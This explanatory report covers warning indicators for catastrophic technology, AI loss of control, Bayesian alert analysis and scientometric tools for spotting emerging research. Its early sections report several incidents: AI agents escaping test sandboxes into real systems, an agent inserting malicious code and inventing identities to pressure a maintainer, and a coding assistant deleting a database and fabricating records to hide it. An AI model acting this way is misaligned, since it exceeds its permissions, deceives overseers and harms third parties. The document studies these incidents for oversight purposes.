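Some warning signs are much easier to observe than others. An AI system that takes resources without permission may leave unusual network connections or permission requests in the logs. Scheming is hidden by definition, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for missing or inconsistent records of the system's reasoning, though these could have other causes.

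They keep the word "indicator" for a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and use "indication" for documented evidence that it has occurred. The indications then feed into a scale of warning levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
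| 3 | Consistent incidents across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm occurs at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the damage. She and her co-authors want policymakers in particular to use the scale to decide when to step in. They also intend it for AI companies and safety researchers, who could agree on their responses before a threshold is crossed.

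But the scale gives no numerical thresholds for separating "isolated" incidents from "multiple" or "widespread" ones, and the February report leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits: control might fail in ways nobody has imagined, systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and AI may act faster than people can respond.

### The incidents of summer 2026

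*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 6 August, soon applied the scale to three disclosures. OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic had found that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cyber tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

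The think tank found unauthorised resource acquisition in all three disclosed incidents. It also found goal misgeneralisation in the OpenAI incident, and deception and manipulation in the British one. It rated the incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all three showed the same indicator.

That rating looks low by the February criteria. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and the British case had three. OpenAI also said that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, which seems to match the growing sophistication described under Level 3. The Level 4 criteria also include three indicators in one case, although it is unclear whether that would be enough without widespread incidents and measurable harm. In defence of the lower rating, the incidents all began in tests, with some safeguards off, and the British institute reported no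 evidence of resulting harm. Still, if careful readers can reach either Level 2 or Level 3 from the same facts, officials will have trouble using the level as a trigger.

A simpler and perhaps more useful finding is that all the incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. An inspector could check for all three before a test starts. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies had moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI could do.

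### Dangers that nobody has listed

A list of indicators only helps with dangers that somebody has already thought of. One way to find others is to ask a group of experts, but in an ordinary meeting the group may adopt its most senior member's main concern.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe a more structured procedure, which conservation scientists use every year and others have applied to bioengineering. About 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each sends a facilitator short summaries of two to five issues. The facilitator circulates the summaries without saying who wrote them, and everyone privately scores each issue for its combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact.

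The facilitator keeps perhaps twice as many issues as the final list needs. At least two or three people then investigate each one. Nobody investigates their own proposal, and the investigators usually work outside the subject. The group meets to discuss the evidence, still without knowing who proposed what, and everyone scores the issues privately again. The top 15 go on the published list.

Private scoring makes it harder for people to follow the most vocal participant or defer to rank. Hiding the proposer's name keeps attention on the issue. Investigators from other fields bring fewer preconceptions. The second round lets people change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues. Wintle and colleagues report that this general approach, known as the Delphi method, has produced better forecasts and group judgements than traditional meetings.

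It can't make up for a badly chosen group, however. Participants also tend to favour important issues that everyone already knows, so organisers may ask each person which issues they had heard of and drop the familiar ones. Averaging the scores is especially worrying for catastrophic risks, because a danger that only two of the 25 experts understand may score poorly for that reason alone. Wintle and colleagues recommend measuring how much the scorers agree. They also allow for "wild cards", issues with consequences so severe that they deserve attention even when there is little evidence.

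Analysts have to turn the topics a scan produces into indicators. Sometimes a single report gives them most of what they need. An Australian system that collects online news about animal and plant diseases, with the help of volunteer experts, picked up a case of oyster herpes virus at a British farm. The farm had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France, and other businesses closed by the disease turned out to be selling their equipment abroad too. Officials now had a specific route to watch, and Australia began blocking it cheaply by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

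### What one alert is worth

A warning sign seldom proves or disproves a threat. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, Zlotnick observed that evidence usually just makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Analysts already express probability with phrases such as "very likely" and "possibly", as he noted in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. He was interested in replacing these phrases with numbers. An analyst would judge each piece of evidence separately, and a formula would combine the judgements.

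The calculation needs three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of all watched cases in which the feared event occurs. The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous cases in which the indicator appears, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it appears.

Imagine that a government watches 100,000 research projects, and that 1 in 1,000 will lead to a disaster. Its indicator has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which sounds fairly good. The results would look like this:

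| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| No alert | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alerts come from dangerous projects, so an alert raises the probability of danger from 0.1 percent to about 1.6 percent. The other 98.4 percent of alerts are false, a figure people often confuse with the false alarm rate, which is still 5 percent. The air force's record before the first Soviet test can be misread in the same way. Of its first 112 alerts, 111 were false, but calculating the false alarm rate also requires knowing how many harmless events set off no alert.

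*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer without the table:

probability of danger after an alert = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

With these numbers, that is 0.0008 divided by 0.05075. A shorter version uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

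The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a sign should count. It is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, in this case 80 ÷ 5 = 16. A sign that is equally common in dangerous and harmless cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however alarming it looks. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 16 gives odds of 16 to 999 after one alert.

For rare dangers, reducing false alarms usually helps more than detecting more true cases. A perfect hit rate would raise the probability of the danger, once the indicator appears, only from 1.6 to 2 percent, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to about 14 percent. The indicator's absence is also informative, provided that somebody looked for it, and lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

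A second alert of the same quality multiplies the odds by 16 again, which raises the probability that a project is dangerous to about 20 percent. In the imaginary portfolio, 64 dangerous projects and about 250 harmless ones would set off both alerts. This calculation assumes that the alerts are independent within each group, so that a harmless project that sets off the first alert is no more likely than other harmless projects to set off the second, and likewise for dangerous projects.

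In practice, alerts often overlap. Two reports may come from the same source, or the same harmless feature of a project may trigger two indicators. Suppose that, among projects that have already set off the first alert, the second appears in 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 45 percent of the harmless ones. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and it raises the probability of danger to about 3 percent rather than 20.

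Overlap between warning signs is a serious problem for the think tank's AI list. In one of its examples, a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 and fabricated records to hide the mistake. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. All three labels rest largely on one act of concealment, so they should count for much less than three independent alerts.

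Some of the indicators may also have low likelihood ratios. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared, in settings including laboratory tests and products in use, yet they also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. They treat insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of AI-generated files, but human programmers write insecure code too. A sign that common is weak evidence of a rare catastrophe, although some systems that look harmless today may turn out not to be.

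### When an alert justifies a response

A 1.6 percent chance of disaster may or may not be worth acting on. If *p* is the probability of the danger, *C* the cost of the response and *L* the loss that the response would avert if the danger is real, the expected benefit of acting is *p* × *L*. Acting is worthwhile when that exceeds *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion. Extra inspections would cost $25 million and prevent half of the loss, so their threshold is $25 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.5 percent. A shutdown would cost $1 billion and prevent the whole loss, so its threshold is 10 percent.

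| Evidence | Probability of danger | Inspect? | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert yet | 0.1% | No | No |
| One alert | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| Two overlapping alerts | 3% | Yes | No |
| Two independent alerts | 20% | Yes | Yes |

So acting on an alert that is probably false can be right, as long as the action takes few resources. The air force's extra flights are an example. They were a way to gather better evidence, which is often the best use of a weak alert.

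The value of a second test depends on how independent it is of the first. If a shutdown is the only response available, an independent test of the same quality is worth up to about $64 million after the first alert. The government would shut down the projects that failed both tests, and the losses averted would exceed the cost of the shutdowns by that amount per original alert. The overlapping test would be worth nothing for this purpose, because even a positive result would leave the probability well below 10 percent.

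Under this rule, warnings also lose value with time, because a late response averts less of the loss, so *L* shrinks and the threshold rises. *C* has to include any harm the response does, or a large enough imagined catastrophe would seem to justify almost anything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst-case loss of control should make it a national security priority. That seems right if making it a priority means paying for research and monitoring. Whether 5 percent would justify stopping a whole industry depends on the cost of stopping it and on how much danger would remain.

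### Where the numbers come from

Ideally, analysts would get all three numbers by counting. They would collect a large set of similar cases and count how many ended in disaster, which would give the base rate. The hit rate would be the share of those disasters in which the sign had appeared beforehand, and the false alarm rate would be the share of the remaining cases in which it had also appeared. Doctors can do something like this with a screening test, because they have thousands of patients and eventually learn who was ill.

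That kind of data is not available for catastrophes. Few or none of each type have occurred, and nobody keeps careful records of the harmless cases. The proceedings of a 2021 National Academies workshop on rare events, held for a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, describe the available data as sparse, noisy and often gathered for other purposes. Focused data collection does not necessarily solve the problem, since efforts to make it more sensitive can also produce more false alarms and missed signals.

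AI companies could count some things that intelligence agencies never could. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in August that Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which its models had reached real systems without permission. This rate is useful because the total number of runs is known, but it measures only how often an indication appeared in one company's tests, not how often such an indication comes before a catastrophe.

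Experts therefore guess, and their guesses differ widely. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and technical experts. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent. This is a forecast of one event rather than a base rate, but an analyst with nothing better might start from it. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise an estimate of 15 percent to 26 percent and an estimate of 75 percent to 86 percent, leaving the two about 60 percentage points apart, as they were before.

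The respondents also split evenly over whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. They did not agree on a threshold for action either. When they were asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent gave a figure below 1 percent, 12 percent gave 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to answer. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent those who already take AI risk seriously.

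News can also distort the guesses. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the summer's loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. Such incidents probably should influence the guesses, but anyone who raises their starting estimate because of them and then also counts them as alerts has used the same evidence twice.

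The CIA had similar trouble when its analysts tried Bayes' rule on real problems. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three such studies, reports many limitations, and calls the most complex study, on the Middle East, the least satisfying. The agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, also published a comparison of Bayesian and conventional warning on the Sino-Soviet border dispute. Analysts faced much the same practical obstacles as they do now, because they had to choose the hypotheses, invent the numbers and decide how far one piece of evidence depended on another.

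Rough guesses are good enough for some decisions. If the base rate in the earlier example could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the probability of danger after a single alert would be between 0.16 and 14 percent. A response with a threshold of 0.1 percent would be worth taking anywhere in that range. The $1 billion shutdown, with its threshold of 10 percent, would be justified only near the top, so a government considering it would have good reason to spend money on narrowing the range first.

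## What can scientific papers and patents reveal?

Papers and patents give analysts something to count. Each record has a date, authors, employers, a title, an abstract and usually citations of earlier work, and the largest databases hold hundreds of millions of records. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov could look through the American physics journals himself, but nobody can do that for all of science today, so analysts use software to find growing subjects. They are looking for *technical emergence*, the process by which a new idea gains users, evidence and practical results, leaving traces in papers and patents.

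### From records to a reading list

Analysts begin by collecting records, either a whole database or the results of a search on one subject. They merge different spellings and translations of the same name or term and group the documents by topic. Software then computes indicators for each topic, such as growth, and ranks the topics. Finally, an expert reads the papers in the top few topics and judges whether they matter.

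How analysts clean the extracted terms affects the results a good deal. In *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, Porter, Garner and colleagues extracted 197,960 words and phrases from the titles and abstracts of papers on big data. They dropped every phrase that occurred only once, which left 31,348, then merged variants and removed general words, which left 22,425. They warn that small choices in the merging determine which variants of a term look important.

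Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each word ends before it can count them. Chinese patents also rarely cite earlier ones, which rules out methods that follow citations. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues had to deal with both problems when they built a monitoring system at the defence contractor BAE Systems (*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*).

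### Burst detection

The simplest sign of emergence is a term that suddenly appears more often. But yearly counts fluctuate, so analysts who flag every year above a threshold pick up brief spikes and split a long rise into pieces whenever there is a quiet year. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) presents a method that avoids both problems, which Kleinberg developed while trying to organise his own email.

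His model assumes that a term is always in one of two states, normal or burst. In the normal state, the expected share of papers using the term is its average over the whole period, *p*₀. In the burst state it is a multiple of that, often double, so *p*₁ = 2*p*₀. If *r* of a year's *d* papers use the term, the cost of assigning that year to state *i* is

cost = −ln [ C(*d*, *r*) × *p*ᵢ^*r* × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*d* − *r*) ]

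C(*d*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* papers from *d*. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing exactly that count, so the cost is low when the state fits the data. Moving from the normal state to the burst state adds γ ln *n* to the cost, where *n* is the number of years and γ is usually 1. Moving back adds nothing. The algorithm finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost.

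In a hypothetical field that publishes 400 papers a year for ten years, 40 of the 4,000 papers use a certain term, so the normal share is 1 percent and the burst share is 2 percent.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the term | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Likelihood ratio, burst to normal | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 4.8 | 0.29 | 20 | 80 |

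The bottom row shows how many times likelier each count is in a burst than in normal times. With ten years of data, the penalty for entering a burst is ln 10, so the ratios in a burst have to multiply to more than 10. Year 7's ratio is only 4.8, but the ratios for years 9 and 10 multiply to well over 10. Adding years 7 and 8 multiplies the total by 4.8 × 0.29, or about 1.4, so the algorithm starts the burst in year 7 and continues it through the quiet year 8. Treating the rise as two bursts would incur the penalty twice.

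An analyst who ran the calculation at the end of year 7 would already have seen a burst. The later, busier years would not yet have raised the average, so eight papers would have stood out more.

Kleinberg tried the method on the titles of computer science conference papers up to 2001. In theoretical computer science, "quantum" began a burst in 1996 that was still going when his data ended. But the algorithm also flagged "data" and "base" in the 1970s, largely because people then wrote "database" as two words, and "how" in the 1980s, when titles beginning "How to" were popular.

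### Emergence scores

Porter and colleagues wanted a measure to separate lasting new subjects from passing fashions. They look for novelty, persistence, growth and community, and divide ten years of records into a three-year base period and a seven-year active period. A term must pass five tests to get a score. The invented term passes all five if more than one research group used it.

| Property | Threshold | Invented term |
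|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Appears in at least 3 different years | 9 years |
| Persistence | Appears in at least 7 records | 40 records |
| Novelty and growth | At least twice as many records in the active period as in the base period | 38 against 2 |
| Novelty | Appears in under 15% of base-period records | 0.2% |
| Community | Has authors from more than one research group | Assumed |

A term that appears equally often every year passes the growth test, because the active period is more than twice as long as the base period.

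The score itself does more of the work:

score = 2*A* + *R* + *S*

*A* is the change between the first three and last three years of the active period. *R* is ten times the change between the last two years and the two before them. *S* is ten times the average yearly change from the middle of the active period to its end. In each case, the analyst divides the number of papers using the term by the square root of the number of papers in the field, or by the sum of the square roots if several years are involved. The square root of 400 is 20, so for the invented term:

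- *A* = 26/60 − 4/60 = 0.37
- *R* = 10 × (22/40 − 12/40) = 2.5
- *S* = 10 × (12/20 − 8/20) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The score is 3.9, well above the cut-off of 1.77. Porter and colleagues wanted a cut-off between 1.5 and 2 and settled on the square root of pi, a choice they call incidental. But the result depends heavily on the latest data. If six papers had used the term in year 10 instead of twelve, it would have scored 1.2 and dropped off the list. This matters in practice because databases are often slow to add the most recent papers.

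Only 36 of 26,093 big data terms scored above the method's cut-off, but some high-scoring terms are still useless. In a set of papers on non-linear programming, a branch of applied mathematics, the top ten included "novel approach" and "model results". High-scoring terms tend to appear in many papers over the next three years, but they were usually common already, and Porter and colleagues concede that they are "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence".

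They put more trust in a second use of the scores, finding out who is working on the high-scoring terms. An analyst adds up the square roots of those terms' scores across an organisation's papers, counting each term once per paper. Porter, Garner and colleagues used emergence scores to compare countries in nanotechnology and ranked China first, followed by the United States, South Korea, India and, to their surprise, Iran. Such a ranking may interest a government more than a list of terms.

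### Citation clusters

Analysts can use citations to find a subject before it has an agreed name. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes a Map of Science that draws on more than 259 million publications. Software groups papers that frequently cite one another into nearly 87,000 clusters. Analysts can rank the clusters by growth, comparing each one's output over the past five years with that of clusters of similar size and age. They can also see which clusters "export" ideas, meaning that papers in other clusters cite them.

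In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) tested this approach with the US Department of Defense as a hypothetical client. They found 34,387 clusters containing at least one paper by authors at the department or its affiliates. They kept those in which such a paper was central or highly cited and had influenced other clusters. From the remaining clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI, they selected those with the most influence on other clusters. That left 17, few enough for six experts in military AI to discuss in one meeting.

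A cluster on forging images and detecting forgeries surprised the experts most. They had known little about this research and thought it might matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that several clusters on robots and navigation could together affect military drones.

But none of the 17 clusters was about large language models, even though the report came out two years after ChatGPT. This was partly because the filters started from the department's own papers. Papers also lag behind discoveries, and the centre redraws the map only every two years, so a very new subject may go unnoticed inside an older cluster. Chinese-language research is under-represented because the use of Chinese databases is restricted. The clusters were less useful to the participants with the largest personal networks, which they had built specifically to spot new technology.

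### Convergence and link prediction

Some dangerous advances may come from combining two ordinary fields. *Early detection of emerging technologies* (2023), from National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada, uses the term *convergence* for when researchers in previously unrelated fields begin to cite each other and collaborate. An analyst can measure convergence by counting the citations between two fields each year and checking whether they are growing faster than the fields themselves.

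Scientific papers can show a technology spreading across fields, as happened with DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A 1991 paper in *Science* described how to use light to build chemicals at chosen spots on a surface, a method later used to make microarrays. Over the next decade or so, papers on microarrays spread through biochemistry, genetics, cancer research, computer science and statistics.

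*Link prediction* is a way to anticipate such combinations. Software builds a network of terms, joining any two that have appeared in the same paper. It then looks for pairs that have not yet appeared together but probably will. The simplest version counts how many neighbours the two terms share. If papers on a certain enzyme and papers on a certain virus mention many of the same proteins, somebody may soon study the enzyme and the virus together. Better versions give less weight to neighbours such as "cell" that connect to almost everything. To test a method, researchers build the network only from papers published before a past date and check which of the predicted links later appeared.

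Analysts can do the same with the categories that patent offices assign to inventions. Researchers at the Seoul National University of Science and Technology analysed patent applications from South Korea's defence research agency to predict which military technologies would converge.

A network of 20,000 terms has about 200 million possible pairs, so even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce roughly 20,000 false predictions. Most of the correct predictions would also be harmless. An analyst would need some other reason to care about one of the two terms, such as a link to a known pathogen.

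### What patents add

Patents show what people hope to make and sell, including at companies that publish few papers. They name inventors and owners, and their claims describe what is supposed to be new. A term's first appearance in a patent can be informative because most scientific ideas never reach one. *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* tracked more than 450,000 concepts that first appeared between 1995 and 2014, and found that only a small proportion moved from papers into patents or clinical trials.

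The drawback of monitoring patents is that patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it. Two of the inventors of the DNA microarray applied for a patent in June 1989, 20 months before the *Science* paper. Under the 18-month rule, their application would have become public only about two months before the paper.

Some patent applications stay hidden for much longer because American law lets the government order inventors to keep them secret if publication could harm national security. Thousands of such orders are in force. Leo Szilard's secret patent on the chain reaction would not have appeared in any public database. Companies can also keep their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

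### The FUSE programme

In September 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies, launched a programme called FUSE to try to automate the whole process of spotting emerging technologies. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, the programme's main hypothesis was that such technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents. Dewey Murdick, the programme's manager, told Federal News Network that most people doing this work had until then used "very manual steps" that nobody had systematically validated.

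Murdick (2010), in slides also titled *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (FUSE), gave prospective contractors a plan for a five-year programme. At the time, an analyst might need months to assess one technical area. Once a month, FUSE was supposed to assess every area of science and technology within 24 hours and provide evidence that an analyst could check. The plan required that experts find more than 80 percent of FUSE's top-ranked areas worth a closer look.

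Murdick wanted the system to work in several languages, partly because patents are distributed across languages so differently from papers. By his rough count, the main English-language indexes held about 55 million papers in English and only 350,000 in Japanese, but 8 million patents in Japanese and 6 million in English. In the end, the programme covered English and Chinese.

The press release *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2011) names four lead contractors: BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International. *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, 2012) lists the rest of BAE's team as Brandeis University, New York University, the firm 1790 Analytics and Rensselaer.

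IARPA had a sensible plan for testing the systems. Experts would write case histories of technologies since 1980, including some that had not taken off, and IARPA would check whether the systems ranked them correctly. It would also add irrelevant documents to see whether the rankings held up. One of Murdick's examples was genetic algorithms, computer methods that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. The first papers on such methods, in the 1950s and 1960s, attracted little follow-up. The field held its first international conference in 1985 and then spread into areas such as chip design and airport scheduling. Cold fusion served as a counterexample, because the excitement about it did not last.

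Two of the teams have published results. BAE's system, ARBITER, calculated more than 200 indicators, and Babko-Malaya and colleagues tested it on patents. They gave it documents up to a certain year and had it predict which terms would become significantly more common over the next three years. On Chinese patents, ARBITER identified 47 percent of the terms that did, and 61 percent of its positive predictions were right. It did less well on English patents.

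The best single clue was how fast a term's use had been growing. The wording around a term also helped a little. Phrases such as "we used [term] for" suggest that people have stopped proposing a technology and started applying it.

One of ARBITER's forecasts shows how an analyst who relies on a single score could overlook a technology. Using patents up to 2007, the system gave "quantum computing" a growth score of zero for the next three years, the lowest of ten computing terms, because the phrase had rarely appeared in patents. But the term ranked first of the ten on another of the system's measures, the number of inventors who used it to describe their own invention.

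McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, report the results of the Columbia team. IARPA gave every team the full text of 3.8 million articles from the publisher Elsevier and 48 million shorter records from the Web of Science database. The programme defined success by how often a term appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. If *r* is a weighted average of recent yearly counts at the time of the forecast and *f* is the same average at the end of the forecast period, then

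impact = (1 − *r*/*f*) × (1 − 1/*f*)

and impact is zero if the term's use has fallen or *f* is below 1. A term that rises from 2 papers a year to 10 has an impact of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

Using data up to 2003, the team forecast the impact of 5,923 terms in 2007. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.39, so the forecasts explained about 15 percent of the variation. The full text of articles was more useful than authors, citations and other catalogue data, even when the catalogue covered far more papers. The test was easier than real forecasting because IARPA's evaluators left out rare terms and used papers published up to 2007 to draw up the list, which an analyst in 2003 would not have had.

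Neither paper reports a score against Murdick's 80 percent target, and both teams tested their systems on past data. In AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security*, Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, explained why that is not enough: "It's pretty easy to predict history." He said IARPA therefore required its forecasters to predict new events, but the public results do not show how well FUSE did this.

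Parts of FUSE continued elsewhere. SRI's system went to a science-search company called Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation then bought. The company's name had no connection to Facebook's later name. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a related programme that used signs from papers and patents to write questions for a large forecasting tournament. Murdick later led the Georgetown centre that built the Map of Science.

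IARPA also paid Battelle, an American research contractor, to build a system to monitor technologies related to epidemics. According to Intelligence Community News' *Battelle developing predictive tech for IARPA*, the system extracts information from text and feeds it into a graph neural network, a kind of AI model that learns from connections between things. The system is supposed to distinguish new ideas from growing scientific agreement. Battelle calls this agreement "convergence", which differs from the meaning used above.

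Battelle says it has validated the model in a first phase, and that analysts will test it in a second, with Chinese sources added. Its announcement gives no hit rate or false alarm rate for what the company calls rare events.

### The paper nobody cites

All these methods measure attention rather than danger. A recipe for making a virus more transmissible could appear in one paper that nobody cites. Porter and colleagues discarded any phrase that occurred only once, which removed 84 percent of the phrases in their big data set. Murdick's plan defined a technical area as a set of at least about 100 related documents.

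A yearly emergence score would have missed nuclear fission, even though it was an unusually popular discovery. A term has to appear in three different years, so "fission" could not have qualified before 1941, and by then physicists had largely stopped publishing on it. A burst detector using monthly counts might have caught it in the spring of 1939, but Szilard had already recognised the danger in January.

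Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the tools only narrow what experts have to read. Probasco and Schoeberl say that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions, and their workshop led six specialists to a subject they had overlooked. BAE's team also worked on ways to show analysts the evidence behind a forecast, as Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues describe in *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting* (2014). The tools are useful to an agency that wants to know which fields are growing and who leads them.

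The case for ranking papers by popularity is weaker when an agency is worried about catastrophe. The ranking saves reading by removing obscure papers, and one of those may be the paper that matters. An agency that relies on it should at least have somebody read a random sample of the excluded papers, or choose some papers by their content instead.

### Language models as readers

Large language models make the second option much cheaper. A model can read every new abstract, in Chinese as well as English, and answer a specific question, such as whether the paper describes a way to make a pathogen resistant to drugs. It can do this even when papers use different terms for the same thing. Probasco and Schoeberl suggest a more modest use: having a model summarise clusters so that experts can judge them faster.

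Early models were unreliable at this kind of work. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations when asked about recent research. The team's own system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers and then writes its answer from what it finds. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

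A model that cites papers accurately may still misjudge which ones are dangerous, and because dangerous papers are rare, most of those it flags may be false alarms. Suppose a model screens 1.2 million biomedical papers a year, about the number added to the PubMed database in 2019, and 100 of them are dangerous. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, experts will receive about 12,000 papers, of which fewer than 1 in 100 is dangerous. The screening still cuts their reading a hundredfold, and it does not depend on how often each paper has been cited.

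Language models are also changing the literature that analysts measure. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", whose use jumped after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A burst detector would flag "delves", just as Kleinberg's flagged "how".

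Output is rising too. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who adopted language models then produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI help it was a sign of a worse one.

Extra papers can create false signs of emergence even if they contain nothing new. In another invented field, 10 of 400 papers use a certain term every year, until AI doubles the field's output in the last two years and 20 of 800 papers use it. The term's share has not changed, so Kleinberg's method would find no burst. But the term's emergence score would be about 3.1, well above the cut-off, because dividing by a square root only partly corrects for the field's growth. Analysts could fix this by using shares instead,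 but shares would also rise if AI-assisted authors favoured fashionable terms.

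## What can funding, purchases and the behaviour of researchers reveal?

Research needs funding before it can produce papers, so grants, contracts, equipment orders and job advertisements can show analysts what a government or company is trying to do, sometimes years before the first paper. But these records are patchier than the scientific literature, and most are evidence of intentions rather than results.

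Maciel, Bayerl and Pinheiro (2019), in *Technical Research Innovations of the US National Security System*, give a rough idea of how long funding precedes publication. They collected 82,239 papers, published from 2009 to 2017, that acknowledged money from American military, intelligence or other security agencies. The number of papers each year correlated most strongly (0.84) with defence research spending five years earlier. They chose the best-fitting lag from only nine years of data, so the true delay could easily be shorter or longer.

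### Grants and private investment

Maciel and colleagues mainly wanted to know what the intelligence agencies were paying for. They used software to group papers that cited the same earlier work into 2,592 narrow research fronts, and then to merge fronts with similar vocabulary into 33 broad fields. The agencies had helped fund only 3.64 percent of all the papers, but about 22 percent of those in quantum information, 26 percent in mathematics and almost none in explosives and propellants.

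A foreign analyst could have learned from this that American intelligence agencies cared about quantum computing, forecasting world events and recognising faces. The interest in quantum computing was already public, since the Director of National Intelligence's office had discussed the subject in a public document on its technology priorities in 2014. Still, the finding suggests that the method can identify a real priority.

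Funding acknowledgements leave large gaps. They name the funder but not the amount. Maciel and colleagues also left out the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, because it funds so many papers. Research that an agency wants to hide won't carry an acknowledgement.

Public databases of grant awards give earlier notice, because they list projects when the money is committed. But applicants describe their work in whatever terms the funder favours, so a new funding programme can make an old subject look new. It is also hard to tell a project's purpose from its award when defensive and offensive research use the same methods.

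Private investment can show which ideas somebody is about to turn into products. Davis and colleagues report that the business experts at the Livermore workshop thought most breakthroughs would stay unused unless an investor picked them up. The National Academies' *Leveraging the Global S&T Community* (2022) urged American intelligence agencies to collect more public information on young foreign companies. But investors follow fashion, and the Livermore panel said they prefer software to hardware. They also look for products that will attract customers, so tracking investment could miss somebody planning to release a pathogen, who doesn't need customers.

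### What the Chinese military asks for and buys

Public tenders are a useful source even when the buyer is secretive, because a military that wants bids from companies it has never worked with has to tell them what it wants.

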